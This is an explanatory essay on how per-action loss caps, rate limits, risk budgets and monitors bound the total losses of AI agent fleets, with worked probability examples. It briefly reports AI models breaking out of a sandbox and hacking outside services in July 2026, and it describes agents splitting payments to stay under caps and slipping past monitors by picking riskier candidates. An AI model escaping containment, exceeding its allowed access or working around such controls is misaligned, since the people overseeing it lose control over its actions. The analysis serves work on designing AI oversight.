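# Per-action loss caps and the total risk from learned agents

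## What a cap on each action limits

A per-action cap limits the loss that a single action may cause. Banks set such caps on card payments, and brokers set them on orders. Companies now also set them on AI agents, meaning programs built on a large language model that use software tools to refund a customer, place an order or delete a file. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tracked downloads of public agent tools. Tools that change something in the outside world, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. A cap is attractive for such agents because checking it takes one comparison and doesn't require knowing why the agent acted. The question is how far a cap on each action also limits the total loss across many actions and agents.

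If a shop's refund agent may pay at most $100 per refund, neither a misplaced decimal point nor a persuasive customer can turn a single refund into a $10,000 loss. But the cap doesn't limit how many refunds the agent pays, ensure that the customers are owed the money, or stop the shop's other agents from making the same mistake at the same time.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a per-action cap. Its *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule that permits one named user to process a refund only when the amount is under $500. The decision depends on who makes the request, which tool it calls and what it contains. It doesn't depend on a running total, so the rule would permit the thousandth $499 refund just as it permitted the first.

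### Kinds of cap

Caps differ in the unit they count and in their level, meaning which actions are counted together. The level can be a single action or the actions of an agent, an account, a firm or a whole market.

A cap on payment or order size limits the money or quantity in one action. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which covers firms that trade by algorithm, requires one limit on the value of an order and another on its volume, because an order for a huge number of very cheap shares can have a low value in euros. It also calls for controls, where appropriate, on exposure to a client, an instrument, a trader, a desk or the firm as a whole.

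A position limit restricts how much of an asset a trader, desk or account may hold. *Position Limits for Derivatives*, from the US futures regulator, the CFTC, allows a speculator to hold up to 1,200 physically settled corn contracts in the month they come due. It generally adds together accounts that share an owner, a controller or a trading strategy, so opening ten accounts does not give one trader ten limits. But a position limit does not count losses, so an algorithm can spend all day buying a few contracts at a time and selling them for less without coming near the limit.

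A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent may take in a given time. The Commission's companion regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires European trading venues to limit the orders that each member sends per second. Anthropic's *Rate limits* caps requests per minute to the company's Claude models and, separately, each customer organisation's monthly spending, at $500 on the lowest standard tier. The monthly limit is an aggregate cap, or budget, which limits the total over a stated period. An organisation can also set limits for its internal workspaces, but the organisation-wide limit still applies if those add up to more.

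A sandbox is an environment whose external controls prevent an agent's actions from reaching the outside world. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company uses sandboxed environments to contain models during research. While the boundary holds, the loss outside is zero however many actions the agent takes, which no cap on the size of each action can guarantee. Once the boundary fails, the sandbox puts no limit on the loss. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

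An approval threshold sends actions above a certain size to a person. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that drafts refunds above a fixed amount for a human to approve and issues the rest without review. Chen keeps the threshold constant so that an agent with plenty of budget left cannot start treating large refunds as small ones. However, the small refunds count as zero against the budget. The threshold also limits only what the agent does alone, since a tired reviewer can still approve a bad refund of any size.

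Contactless card payments show how much the total risk depends on the level at which a limit applies. The EU rule, *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, lets a payment provider skip the identity check for a payment of up to €50, provided that either earlier payments since the last check total no more than €150 or the customer has made no more than five in a row. The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains that a provider applies only one of these two limits, so a provider that limits the count can allow five payments of €50, or €250, without a check. The EBA also has providers count separately for a plastic card and for its digital copy on a phone, even when both draw on one account, which raises the total to €500. Britain has since dropped the fixed amounts. Under the FCA's *Article 11 Contactless payments at point of sale* (2026), a provider may skip the check on any contactless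 payment that it identifies as low-risk.

### Cap × rate × time

Suppose that the cap really is the most one action can lose, that the agent can act only so many times per second, and that someone eventually stops it. Then:

total loss ≤ cap × actions per second × seconds until someone stops the agent

Most rate limits let short bursts through, which adds a term. A common design, and the one Anthropic uses, is the token bucket. Picture a bucket that holds at most *B* tokens and refills at *r* tokens per second. Each action removes one token, and an agent that finds the bucket empty has to wait. In *T* seconds the agent can use up whatever the bucket held at the start, at most *B*, plus whatever flowed in, at most *rT*. With a cap of *c* per action, the total loss *L* therefore satisfies

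$$L \le c\,(rT + B).$$

The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* proves the traffic bound used here. It adds that *N* such streams together obey the same bound with the rate and burst each multiplied by *N*.

A cap on each action limits the loss from that action without relying on statistics or trust in the agent, even if the agent is confused or malicious. The total loss over many actions can still be large.

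If we ignore the burst and the refund agent pays one refund per second, each second of error can cost up to $100. The European Commission requires trading firms' monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of the event. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A shop that matched both times, with an employee who decided instantly, would lose at most $4,000 over the 40 seconds. If the alert arrives at eight in the evening and nobody reads it until eight the next morning, the shop could lose up to $4.3 million. Halving the cap to $50 would reduce that to about $2.2 million. Keeping the original cap but having someone respond within an hour would reduce it to about $360,000.

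The three factors have equal weight in the formula, but some can vary much more than others. A shop that lowers its cap from $100 to $10 reduces its possible total loss only tenfold, and its agent can then hardly refund anything. The time until someone stops the agent can range from seconds to years, and most of it usually passes before anyone notices the problem. OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds excludes that delay because it is measured from the decision to act.

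Fraud by staff gives a sense of how long losses can go unnoticed. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of 2,402 cases by ACFE, an association of fraud examiners, found that a typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection and that the median loss was $104,000. That loss equals 1,040 refunds of $100, or fewer than three a day for a year, and no workable rate limit would block that pace. *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, by the accounting firm Porte Brown, gives the ACFE figures by duration: a median of $40,000 for frauds caught within six months, against $1.12 million for those that ran longer than five years. Duration presumably doesn't explain the whole difference, since ACFE also found that owners and executives cause median losses more than nine times those of ordinary employees, and senior people may well be better placed to keep a fraud going.

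### From one action to the total

A shop that sets a $100 cap on each action and stops worrying is assuming that the cap also limits its total losses. That assumption can fail in four ways, which undermine different parts of the reasoning.

The simplest way for losses to grow despite a cap on each action is for the agent to take too many actions. The bound on the total still holds, but it is large. The best-known case is probably the trading firm Knight Capital's loss in 2012. An agent can also split a large action into small ones. If it may not pay $1,500 at once, it can pay fifteen refunds of $100. It could do this without scheming, simply by learning through trial and error that large refunds fail and small ones go through. Lowering the cap doesn't help, because it only raises the number of pieces. It does help to count something that splitting doesn't change, such as the total per customer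 or per order. The European Commission also requires European trading firms to count repetitions. After a set number of repeated executions of a strategy, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

Failures can also occur together. Forty refund agents have forty times the ceiling of one, whether they fail on the same day or on forty different days. But hardly anyone sets aside that much money, because people assume that even on a bad day only a few agents will go wrong. Network engineers plan in a similar way. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* notes that the combined burst reaches its full size only if all the streams "gang up" at one instant, so it is often possible to plan for much less. That is sensible for unrelated senders of data but not for agents built on one model, since, as Stein points out, a fault in the model reaches every agent that runs on it.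 A shared signal can have the same effect without any fault. In a simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026), fifty purchasing agents all reacted to one price alert and together exceeded their owner's risk limit, although each stayed within its own cap.

Some actions also change how much harm later actions do. The bound multiplies one fixed cap by the number of actions, which is correct only if the hundredth action can do no more damage than the first. Selling shares pushes the price down, so the next sale of the same size loses more. The European Commission accounts for this by requiring firms to adjust their risk limits as the effect of their orders on the market changes. Later refunds can also do more harm than earlier ones. If a refund empties the shop's account and the shop then misses its payroll, that refund costs far more than $100.

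Last, the cap may not measure the harm that matters. An agent that pays a correct refund of $20 but attaches another customer's address to the receipt stays well under its limit. The monthly spending cap on Claude covers what a customer pays for the model, not the harm its actions cause, and a few dollars' worth of computation is enough to delete a database. Even for financial losses, the amount on the order is a rough guide. Mohammadi notes that a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract leave very different losses after every attempt at recovery. Mohammadi proposes measuring each action by the loss that is likely to remain, and keeping separate accounts where money, lost data, downtime and legal exposure have no common unit. Someone then has to estimate those losses, and if an estimate is too low, the cap does not limit the action's actual harm.

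### What "bounded" can mean

People who call an agent's losses bounded may be making any of four very different claims. An agent might lose nothing on 999 days out of 1,000 and $100,000 on the other, with each day independent of the rest.

The agent's losses can never exceed $100,000 a day. Multiplying the cap on each action by the rate of actions and the time gives a hard limit of this kind. The agent's average loss is also limited, to $100 a day. Much of the theory of safe learning uses averages. For example, in a constrained Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions, the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit.

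A limit on the bad tail restricts losses on unusually bad days. One measure is value-at-risk, the amount that losses will stay within with a stated probability. At 95%, this agent's value-at-risk is zero, because it loses nothing on far more than 95% of days. Expected shortfall, the average loss over a stated share of the worst days, includes the rare large loss that value-at-risk leaves out here. In every 1,000 days, the worst 5% are 50 days. One of them costs $100,000 and the other 49 cost nothing, so the average is $2,000.

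The remaining claim is a limit on the chance of any catastrophe. If a loss of $100,000 would close the shop, the shop has about a 31% chance of closing within a year. The vendor could still truthfully advertise the same agent as having an average loss of $100 a day and a 95% value-at-risk of zero.

A hard ceiling on loss also limits the average loss and the tail, though perhaps at a uselessly high level. It rules out catastrophe only if it is below the loss that would count as catastrophic. For irreversible events, the natural control is a limit on the number of steps. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) shows how to convert a tolerated chance of losing control into a maximum number of steps, using the fact that allowing more steps never lowers that chance. If each step carries a one in 10,000 risk of losing control and nothing else ends the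 run, a tolerance of 1% allows at most 100 steps.

Proofs and economic models show which of these limits follow from which assumptions, and simulations and experiments with learned agents test what happens when those assumptions fail. Enforcement records from financial trading and reports on AI agents in use show how well such limits have worked in practice.

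## How capped losses add up

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 payments a day. Each payment has a cap of $1,000 and a 1% chance of going wrong, in which case the company loses the full $1,000. The company could survive losing $500,000 in a day. Whether the cap keeps the daily loss under that figure depends almost entirely on whether the payments go wrong together.

### The certain ceiling

If *n* actions can each lose at most *c*, together they can lose at most *n* × *c*. If the caps differ, the maximum total loss is their sum. For this company the maximum is $10 million, twenty times what it can survive. No lower limit is guaranteed, because the cap doesn't rule out a day on which every payment fails.

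The company could bring the ceiling down to $500,000 by cutting the cap to $50, or by keeping the $1,000 cap and allowing only 500 payments a day. Either would work, but both have drawbacks. With 500 payments a day, the average daily loss is $5,000, so the company would give up 95% of its payments and, on an average day, lose only 1% of what it can bear to lose. Mohammadi similarly objects that any collective cap that counts every action at face value is safe only when it is too conservative to be useful.

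A budget shared by the whole fleet wastes less, because one agent can use what another leaves over. But if the budget counts all payments, the agents have to stop after the first $500,000, whether or not those payments were correct. Counting only losses requires someone to recognise each loss before the next payment goes out, which is often impossible for a mistaken payment.

### Independent failures

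Most companies would accept a loss ceiling that holds on nearly all days, rather than every day. The average daily loss is 10,000 × 1% × $1,000, or $100,000. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical day strays from that average. A single payment has a variance of 1,000² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9,900, so its standard deviation *σ* is about $99.50.

When failures are independent, their variances add. The variance of the day's total loss is 10,000 × 9,900 = 99 million, so the standard deviation is about $10,000. Losses on a typical day are therefore between $90,000 and $110,000. With four times as many payments, the average daily loss would quadruple, but the standard deviation would only double, because losses above and below the average partly cancel out.

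The cap also makes it possible to bound the chance of a very bad day. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general result, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If *S* is the total of *n* independent losses, each between 0 and *c*, then

$$P(S - E[S] \ge t) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{n c^2}\right),$$

where *E*[*S*] is the average total and *t* is any positive amount. For the company to lose more than $500,000, the total must exceed its average by $400,000. Putting that in for *t* gives *e*⁻³², less than one in 70 trillion. The cap matters a great deal here, since halving *c* quadruples the exponent for the same *t*. So if the payments really do fail independently, a $1,000 cap is ample protection, even though the certain ceiling is far too high.

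### Correlated failures

The correlation *ρ* between two payments measures how far they fail together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail on the same days. The variance of a sum contains one term for each payment and one for each ordered pair of payments. There are *n* payments with variance *σ*², and *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, each adding *ρσ*². Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2 = n\sigma^2\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

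With a correlation of 0.1, the bracket comes to about 1,001, so the variance is a thousand times larger than before and the standard deviation rises from about $10,000 to about $315,000. The average loss is still $100,000, and the risk of each individual payment is unchanged.

With a correlation of 0.1, once one payment has failed, the chance that any other given payment fails that day is 10.9% instead of 1%. Much smaller correlations also matter, because they apply across nearly 100 million ordered pairs of payments.

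| Correlation between payments | Standard deviation of the day's loss | Number of independent payments that would spread the risk as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | $33,000 | 909 |
| 0.01 | $100,000 | 99 |
| 0.1 | $315,000 | 10 |
| 1 | $995,000 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the company's total loss varies about as much as if it were making ten independent payments of $1 million each. At 0.001, the failure of one payment raises another's chance of failing only from 1% to 1.1%, yet the standard deviation of the total loss is more than three times what it would be if failures were independent. Once *nρ* is well above 1, the standard deviation grows almost in proportion to the number of payments, so making more payments does little to average out the risk. The formula shows how small the correlation must be for losses to average out, but only experiments can show how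 correlated the failures of real agents are.

### When each action depends on earlier ones

A learning agent's payments are not independent even if no outside event links them, because the result of one payment affects how the agent makes the next. Hoeffding's result has a version for such sequences. The conditional average is the average loss to expect from a payment, given everything that happened before it. The surprise is the actual loss minus this conditional average, so the surprises average zero. Mathematicians call such surprises martingale differences, and Azuma (1967) studied them in *Weighted Sums of Certain Dependent Random Variables*.

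*On Concentration and Revisited Large Deviations Analysis of Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2011) states the resulting inequality. If no surprise is larger than *c* in either direction, then

$$P\bigl(|\text{sum of the } n \text{ surprises}| \ge t\bigr) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2nc^2}\right).$$

Suppose the conditional average never exceeds $10, whatever has happened before. Then the conditional averages add up to at most $100,000, and the surprises add $400,000 or more on at most one day in about 1,500. This bound is far weaker than one in 70 trillion, mainly because this form of the inequality allows each surprise to be as large as $1,000 in either direction. Freedman's inequality, which *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) also sets out, uses the variance of the surprises as well as their size. Failures are rare here, so the variance is small,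 and the total exceeds about $157,000 on at most one day in a million.

Dependence alone doesn't ruin the bound, but a rising conditional average does, because both inequalities limit only the surprises. Suppose the agent slowly becomes more lenient, and its chance of making a bad payment climbs steadily from 1% to 21% over the day. The conditional averages now add up to $1.1 million. Azuma's inequality still holds, and it all but guarantees that the loss is within $400,000 of that total, so the company almost certainly loses more than it can survive. An agent that fails every time produces no surprises and loses $10 million.

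This also explains how the inequality can allow for dependence even though a correlation of 0.1 raises the risk so much. On a bad day, early failures raise the expected loss from later payments, and Azuma's inequality only limits how far losses stray from that higher expectation. To use it as a safety guarantee, the company has to keep the chance of failure at 1% *whatever has happened before*, which a cap on the size of each loss doesn't do. After a hundred successful frauds by one method, for example, the next attempt must be no more likely to work than the first was.

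### A shock that hits every payment

Two companies can have a correlation of about 0.1 between payment failures and nearly the same standard deviation of daily losses, but very different worst days. In the first company, 10.9% of payments fail on about nine days in a hundred, and none fail on other days. Each bad day costs about $1.09 million. In the second company, payments fail independently with a 1% chance on ordinary days, but each day also brings a 0.1% chance of a common shock, such as a faulty model update, that makes every payment fail and costs $10 million. The correlation in the second company is 0.09, and the standard deviation is $313,000, compared with $315,000 in the first.

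It is tempting to think that a larger fleet would dilute the shock, as it dilutes ordinary bad luck. Busse, Dacorogna and Kratz (2013), in *The impact of systemic risk on the diversification benefits*, show why it doesn't, using an insurer with many equal policies. Applied to the payments, with *p* the chance of failure on an ordinary day, *q* the chance during a shock and *s* the chance of a shock, their result for the variance of the average loss per payment is

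$$\mathrm{Var}(S/n) = \frac{c^2\bigl[s\,q(1-q) + (1-s)\,p(1-p)\bigr]}{n} + c^2\,s(1-s)(q-p)^2.$$

The first term comes from chance variation in individual payments and shrinks as *n* grows. The second comes from uncertainty about whether there will be a shock and does not depend on *n*. With no chance of a shock, going from 10,000 payments to a million cuts the standard deviation of the average loss from $1.00 per payment to $0.10. With a 0.1% chance of a shock, the same increase cuts it only from $31.31 to $31.29, while the total at stake in a shock grows from $10 million to $1 billion.

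### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

The standard deviation barely distinguishes the company with bad days from the company with rare shocks, so risk managers usually look at the tail of the distribution. In symbols, the value-at-risk of a loss *L* at level *α*, such as 95% or 99%, is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \min\{q : P(L > q) \le 1-\alpha\}.$$

Expected shortfall averages the value-at-risk over all levels from *α* upwards:

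$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du.$$

For the 10,000 payments, the two measures give the following daily figures.

| | Independent failures | Nine bad days in a hundred | 0.1% common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $100,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Standard deviation | $10,000 | $315,000 | $313,000 |
| 99% value-at-risk | $124,000 | $1.1 million | $124,000 |
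| 99% expected shortfall | $128,000 | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
| 99.9% expected shortfall | $135,000 | $1.2 million | $10 million |

The 99% value-at-risk is the same with or without the shock, because the shock happens on fewer than 1% of days. Busse and colleagues found the same problem in their model. With 10,000 policies and a 0.1% chance of a crisis, the amount the insurer had to charge each customer for holding capital hardly changed when they calculated the capital from value-at-risk, but rose almost ninefold when they used expected shortfall. Expected shortfall can also hide differences, because it is an average. At the 99% level, it is about the same for the company that can lose $10 million as for the one whose bad days cost $1.09 million, and it distinguishes them only at the 99.9% level.

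A second weakness of value-at-risk is that agents can each stay within their share of a limit while their combined positions exceed the whole limit. For example, suppose two independent positions each lose 100 with probability 4% and otherwise lose nothing. Each has a 95% value-at-risk of 0, because 4% is less than 5%. The chance that at least one of them loses is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the 95% value-at-risk of the two together is 100. If two agents held one position each, both would comply with a value-at-risk limit of 0, but their owner, who holds both positions, would exceed it.

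In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have. Larger losses in every case should mean more risk, doubling a position should double its risk, and adding a guaranteed loss of $1 should raise the risk by exactly $1. The fourth property, subadditivity, requires that two positions together carry no more risk than the sum of their separate risks. Value-at-risk is not subadditive, as the example shows. Expected shortfall has all four properties, and in the example it is 80 for each position and about 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160.

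Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) defended value-at-risk in *Subadditivity re–examined*. They found, in theory and by simulation, that it is subadditive in most practical applications, so subadditivity alone is no reason to prefer a more complicated measure. That may well be right for a portfolio of shares, whose prices move a little every day. The result is less reassuring for capped actions by software agents, which usually lose nothing and occasionally lose the full amount, much like the two positions above.

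Limits on expected shortfall do add up across agents. If each of *n* agents has an expected shortfall of at most *b*, then the fleet's is at most *n* × *b*, however the failures depend on one another. But this bound can be needlessly high, even equal to the sum of the caps. A single payment that fails 1% of the time has a 99% value-at-risk of $0 and a 99% expected shortfall of $1,000, which is the cap. Across 10,000 payments, the values-at-risk add up to $0 and the expected shortfalls to $10 million. If the payments fail independently, the correct total is around $125,000 by either measure. This total can't be calculated from the separate figures alone, because it also depends on how the failures are related.

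### Agents that share a model

Agents that run on the same AI model have an obvious source of common shocks. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary monograph by two economists at the US Federal Reserve, prove that such a shock leaves a floor under a fleet's expected shortfall, whatever the fleet's size. They write each agent's loss as the sum of two parts. One is the agent's own bad luck, which is independent of the other agents' and has an average of *μ*. The other is a shared shock that occurs with probability *p* and adds *M* to the average agent's loss. If *p* is no larger than 1 − *τ*, where *τ* is the level of the expected shortfall, then as the fleet grows

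$$\mathrm{ES}_\tau(\text{average loss per agent}) \to \frac{Mp}{1-\tau} + \mu.$$

In a large fleet, the losses due to each agent's own luck average out to *μ*, and only the shock remains uncertain. The average loss per agent is then *μ*, or *μ* + *M* if the shock occurs. Expected shortfall covers the worst 1 − *τ* of cases. Since the shock's probability *p* is smaller than 1 − *τ*, all the shocks fall among those worst cases and make up a fraction *p*/(1 − *τ*) of them.

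In the payments example, payments lose $10 on average on ordinary days and $1,000 in a shock, so *M* is $990. With a shock probability of 0.1% and a level of 99%, the floor is $990 × 0.1 + $10, or $109 per payment. The average loss is $11, and without the shock the expected shortfall per payment of a large fleet would approach $10. Making more payments cannot bring the expected shortfall per payment below $109, but lowering the cap can, because *M* cannot be larger than the cap. A $500 cap would halve the floor, but it would also halve the largest payment an agent can make.

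Nagaraj and Lee conclude that firms and regulators should limit shared dependence on any single model. This is sound advice, but their measure may not show the benefit. Suppose the company splits its payments equally between two models, each with its own independent 0.1% chance of a shock. Shocks are then twice as frequent and half as large. The worst 1% of days still contains nearly all of them, so the 99% expected shortfall stays at about $1.1 million. With twenty models it falls to about $0.6 million, because shocks happen on about 2% of days and no longer all fit into the worst 1%. The most extreme losses shrink even with two models. The average over the worst 0.1% of days drops from $10 million to about $5 million, which may matter most to a company that fails at some fixed loss.

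The insurance model of Busse and colleagues behaves the same way. In the model, a policy can suffer a loss on six occasions a year. In one version a crisis covers all six, and in another each occasion has its own chance of a crisis. For an insurer with 10,000 policies, separating the crises reduced the charge based on expected shortfall from 2.97 to 0.56 per policy when the chance of a crisis was 1%, but only from 0.32 to 0.31 when it was 0.1%.

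Nagaraj and Lee also simulated a fleet of customer-service agents, leaving out faults that spread from one agent to another. They calculated the buffer each agent needs to cover its recoverable financial losses at the 99% level. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs $153, which is much closer to the average loss of $59. If the 256 agents share a model, each needs $782. The parameters are illustrative, so the ratio of about five between the two fleets is not an estimate for any real system. The fleet on a shared model still benefits from diversification, since $782 is only about a third of what a single agent needs, although Nagaraj and Lee say it gets essentially no benefit. Some benefit probably remains because the shared factor in the simulation accounts for only part of the risk.

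A company can also underestimate a single agent's expected loss if it treats three factors as independent and multiplies their averages: how often the agent does something harmful, how much of the damage remains after recovery, and how far the damage reaches. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer sessions, each with up to twelve consequential actions. In 3% of sessions, an attack worsened all three factors at once. In those sessions, the chance of a financially harmful action rose from 0.4% to 18% per step, the share of damage that the company could recover fell from 85% to 25%, and the reach of each harmful action grew two and a half times. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average in the simulation was $1,775, about 2.1 times as much.

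These parameters are illustrative too, and the factor of 2.1 depends on how Nagaraj and Lee built the joint movement into the simulation. But multiplying averages gives too low an average loss whenever the quantities tend to rise together. The error was far larger in the tail. Attacked sessions made up 98% of the worst 1% of sessions, and the 99.9% value-at-risk was about $373,000, or 210 times the average loss.

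A company that chooses a cap based on its normal recovery rate can underestimate its losses in an attack. If it normally recovers 85% of a mistaken payment, a $1,000 cap seems to limit the lasting loss to about $150. If an attack cuts recovery to 25%, a $1,000 payment leaves a lasting loss of $750, five times what the company expected, even though the cap still limits the amount paid.

Testing agents one at a time can reveal this kind of dependence if the tests include attacks, but it cannot reveal dependence between agents. When Nagaraj and Lee raised the correlation between attacks on different sessions from 0.55 to 0.80, all their single-session limits held, because the losses within each session did not change. Likewise, tests of individual payments would give the same results whether the standard deviation of a fleet's daily losses was $10,000 or $315,000.

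## Small chances of irreversible harm, repeated

A dollar limit does little good for some harms. An agent can delete the only copy of a customer database in one action, and the company can't get the data back. The company can instead limit the probability, letting the agent take an action only if the chance of catastrophe is at most, say, one in a thousand. But the total chance of catastrophe still grows as the agent takes more of these risky actions.

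### How the chance builds up

If each action causes a catastrophe with probability *h*, independently of the rest, the agent gets through *T* actions without one with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

$$1-(1-h)^T.$$

With *h* at 0.1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5% after 100 actions, 63% after 1,000 and 86% after 2,000. The curve flattens as *T* grows only because a catastrophe has probably happened by then.

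Correlation made the worst days far worse for the payments, but if one catastrophe is enough to ruin the company, correlation lowers the chance of having any. The same limit on each action therefore allows very different total risks. If a hidden defect made all 1,000 actions fail together or not at all, the chance of a catastrophe would fall to 0.1%. If exactly one action were bound to fail and nobody knew which, each would still carry a 0.1% risk, but a catastrophe would be certain.

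The risk builds up differently when a harm takes several steps. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, model a dangerous task as *k* milestones that an agent must pass in order, with a small probability *p* of success on each attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing within *B* attempts is about *Bp*^*k*. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about (*Bp*)^*k*/*k*!. With two milestones and a *p* of 0.1%, an agent that has to start over finishes about 0.01% of the time within 100 attempts and 0.02% within 200. An agent that keeps its progress finishes about 0.46% of the time within 100 attempts and 1.7% within 200, so doubling the attempts nearly quadruples its chance.

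Suppose testers try an agent ten times at each of four milestones and it fails every time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that this record supports, at 97.5% confidence, a risk of at most 1% for up to 169 attempts if failures erase progress, but for only 10 if progress carries over. A company that limits attempts therefore has to know what a failed attempt leaves behind, such as a stolen password that still works.

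Runs also end for harmless reasons. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* allows for this by giving each step a chance *e* of a harmful escape and a chance *g* that the agent finishes or stops safely. The chance of an escape within *K* steps is then

$$\frac{e}{e+g}\left[1-(1-e-g)^K\right].$$

If *e* is 0.1% and *g* is 0.9%, the risk of an escape levels off at 10%, however long the run lasts. A company that tolerates a 5% risk could allow 68 steps, compared with 51 if only an escape could end the run, and one that tolerates 10% would need no step limit. Making agents better at giving up therefore improves safety. But the 10% ceiling applies to a single run. A company that starts a hundred independent runs, each with a 10% risk, is almost certain to have an escape.

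### Dividing a total allowance

To work backwards from a tolerable total to a limit on each action, a company can use the union bound. If *H*₁, …, *H*_*T* are the events that each action causes a catastrophe, then

$$P(H_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } H_T) \le P(H_1)+\dots+P(H_T).$$

Adding the probabilities counts any outcome with two catastrophes twice, so the sum can be too high but never too low, however the actions depend on one another. A company that tolerates a 1% chance of catastrophe over 1,000 actions can allow each action a chance of one in 100,000. If the actions were independent, the true total would be 0.995%, so the sum is only slightly higher than a calculation that assumes independence. The sum becomes useless as a bound only when it is large. For 2,000 actions at 0.1% each, it is 200%.

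The risk allowance need not be divided equally. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for tracking AI risk over time, splits it evenly over three components of risk and all future steps, which is simple but not necessarily efficient. With a 1% allowance and 1,000 steps, each component gets a share of one in 300,000 at each step. *CENTRY* also subtracts the possible error in the risk estimates from each share, so if the estimates could be off by one in 300,000, only an action with an estimated risk of zero would pass.

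*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) proves that dividing a total failure allowance equally among steps gives the best guarantee of overall success, when each step's failure limit holds given that all earlier steps went well. The gain is small. Ten steps that share a 10% allowance equally have a guaranteed success rate of 90.4%, compared with 90% if one step gets the whole allowance. Li acknowledges that giving harder steps a larger share may work better in practice.

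### Charging for actions that can do harm

Equal shares also waste allowance on steps that can't do harm. A coding agent repairing a live service may create a dozen helper agents, or branches, to diagnose the fault and draft patches, and those may create helpers of their own. Most work on a disposable copy of the code. Only a branch that asks to deploy a patch or read a password can cause a catastrophe.

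Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proposes Progressive Risk Vesting, in which the whole tree of agents shares one budget *δ*, the tolerable chance of catastrophe in the episode. Only requests for dangerous actions draw on this budget; work inside the sandbox uses none of it. When a branch makes such a request, a separate component, the governor, first applies any fixed rules about permissions and destinations. It then estimates an upper limit on the action's risk. If enough of the budget remains, the governor deducts that amount and authorises one execution. Otherwise it refuses or asks for a narrower request.

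The amount deducted from an agent's budget for an action isn't returned if the action turns out well, and a retry requires a further deduction. A request that a person has approved still has to pass the gate and is still deducted from the budget. An agent may give part of its budget to agents it creates, but it can't copy the budget, so creating more agents doesn't increase the total.

To state the guarantee, let *H*_*i* be the event that the *i*-th approved action causes a catastrophe, *a*_*i* the charge for it, and *F*_*i*−1 everything the governor could observe before approving it, including whatever led the agent to pick that action. Wang requires that

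$$P(H_i \mid F_{i-1}) \le a_i \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i a_i \le \delta.$$

The proof takes one line:

$$P\Bigl(\bigcup_i H_i\Bigr) \le \sum_i P(H_i) = \sum_i E\bigl[P(H_i \mid F_{i-1})\bigr] \le E\Bigl[\sum_i a_i\Bigr] \le \delta.$$

The proof starts from the union bound, rewrites each probability as the average of its conditional values, and replaces those values with the charges, whose total never exceeds the budget. It holds even if the branches depend on one another and the tree grows in response to what the agents find.

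If every dangerous action uses the same amount of the risk budget, the budget amounts to a limit on the number of those actions. But it covers only one episode. A company that allows a 1% risk of catastrophe on each repair job could reach a 50% chance of catastrophe after 69 independent jobs, so it also needs a yearly budget. Work in the sandbox uses none of the budget, which is safe only while the sandbox contains the agent. OpenAI's sandbox failed to do this in July 2026.

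Wang compares this scheme with one that deducts from the risk budget each time an agent creates a branch. With a budget of 5% and a deduction of 1% per branch, the alternative allows at most five branches. Progressive Risk Vesting lets the parent create fourteen and act on the most promising, with a single 1% deduction. In 100,000 simulated episodes, this raised the average value of the result, after subtracting computing costs, by 5.75%. But the simulation keeps the deduction at 1% whether the parent picks from five candidates or fourteen, and picking can itself change the risk.

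### How selection changes the risk

In Wang's counterexample, half of all candidates are harmless and the other half each carry a risk of 2*r*, so a monitor that rates every candidate at *r* is right on average. But if the parent has a signal that separates the two halves and acts only on candidates from the dangerous half, each action it takes has a risk of 2*r*.

This could easily happen without any bad intent. For example, the parent might prefer patches that rewrite the database because they look more thorough. With *r* at 0.1%, a 1% budget would allow ten patches, and their true combined risk would be about 2%. The error can also be much larger than a factor of two. If one candidate in a hundred carried all the risk, the average could still be 0.1%, but each dangerous patch would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Ten such patches would have a 65% chance of causing at least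 one.

For a list of actions fixed in advance, the union bound requires only average risks. Averages are no longer enough once the agent chooses actions based on what it has seen, which is why Wang's condition covers everything the governor knew, including how the request arose. The condition is demanding, and Wang doesn't show how to meet it. A trained monitor's score does not automatically satisfy it. Developers could check the monitor's estimates under the selection process used in deployment, but a change in the tasks or a deliberate attack may still invalidate them.

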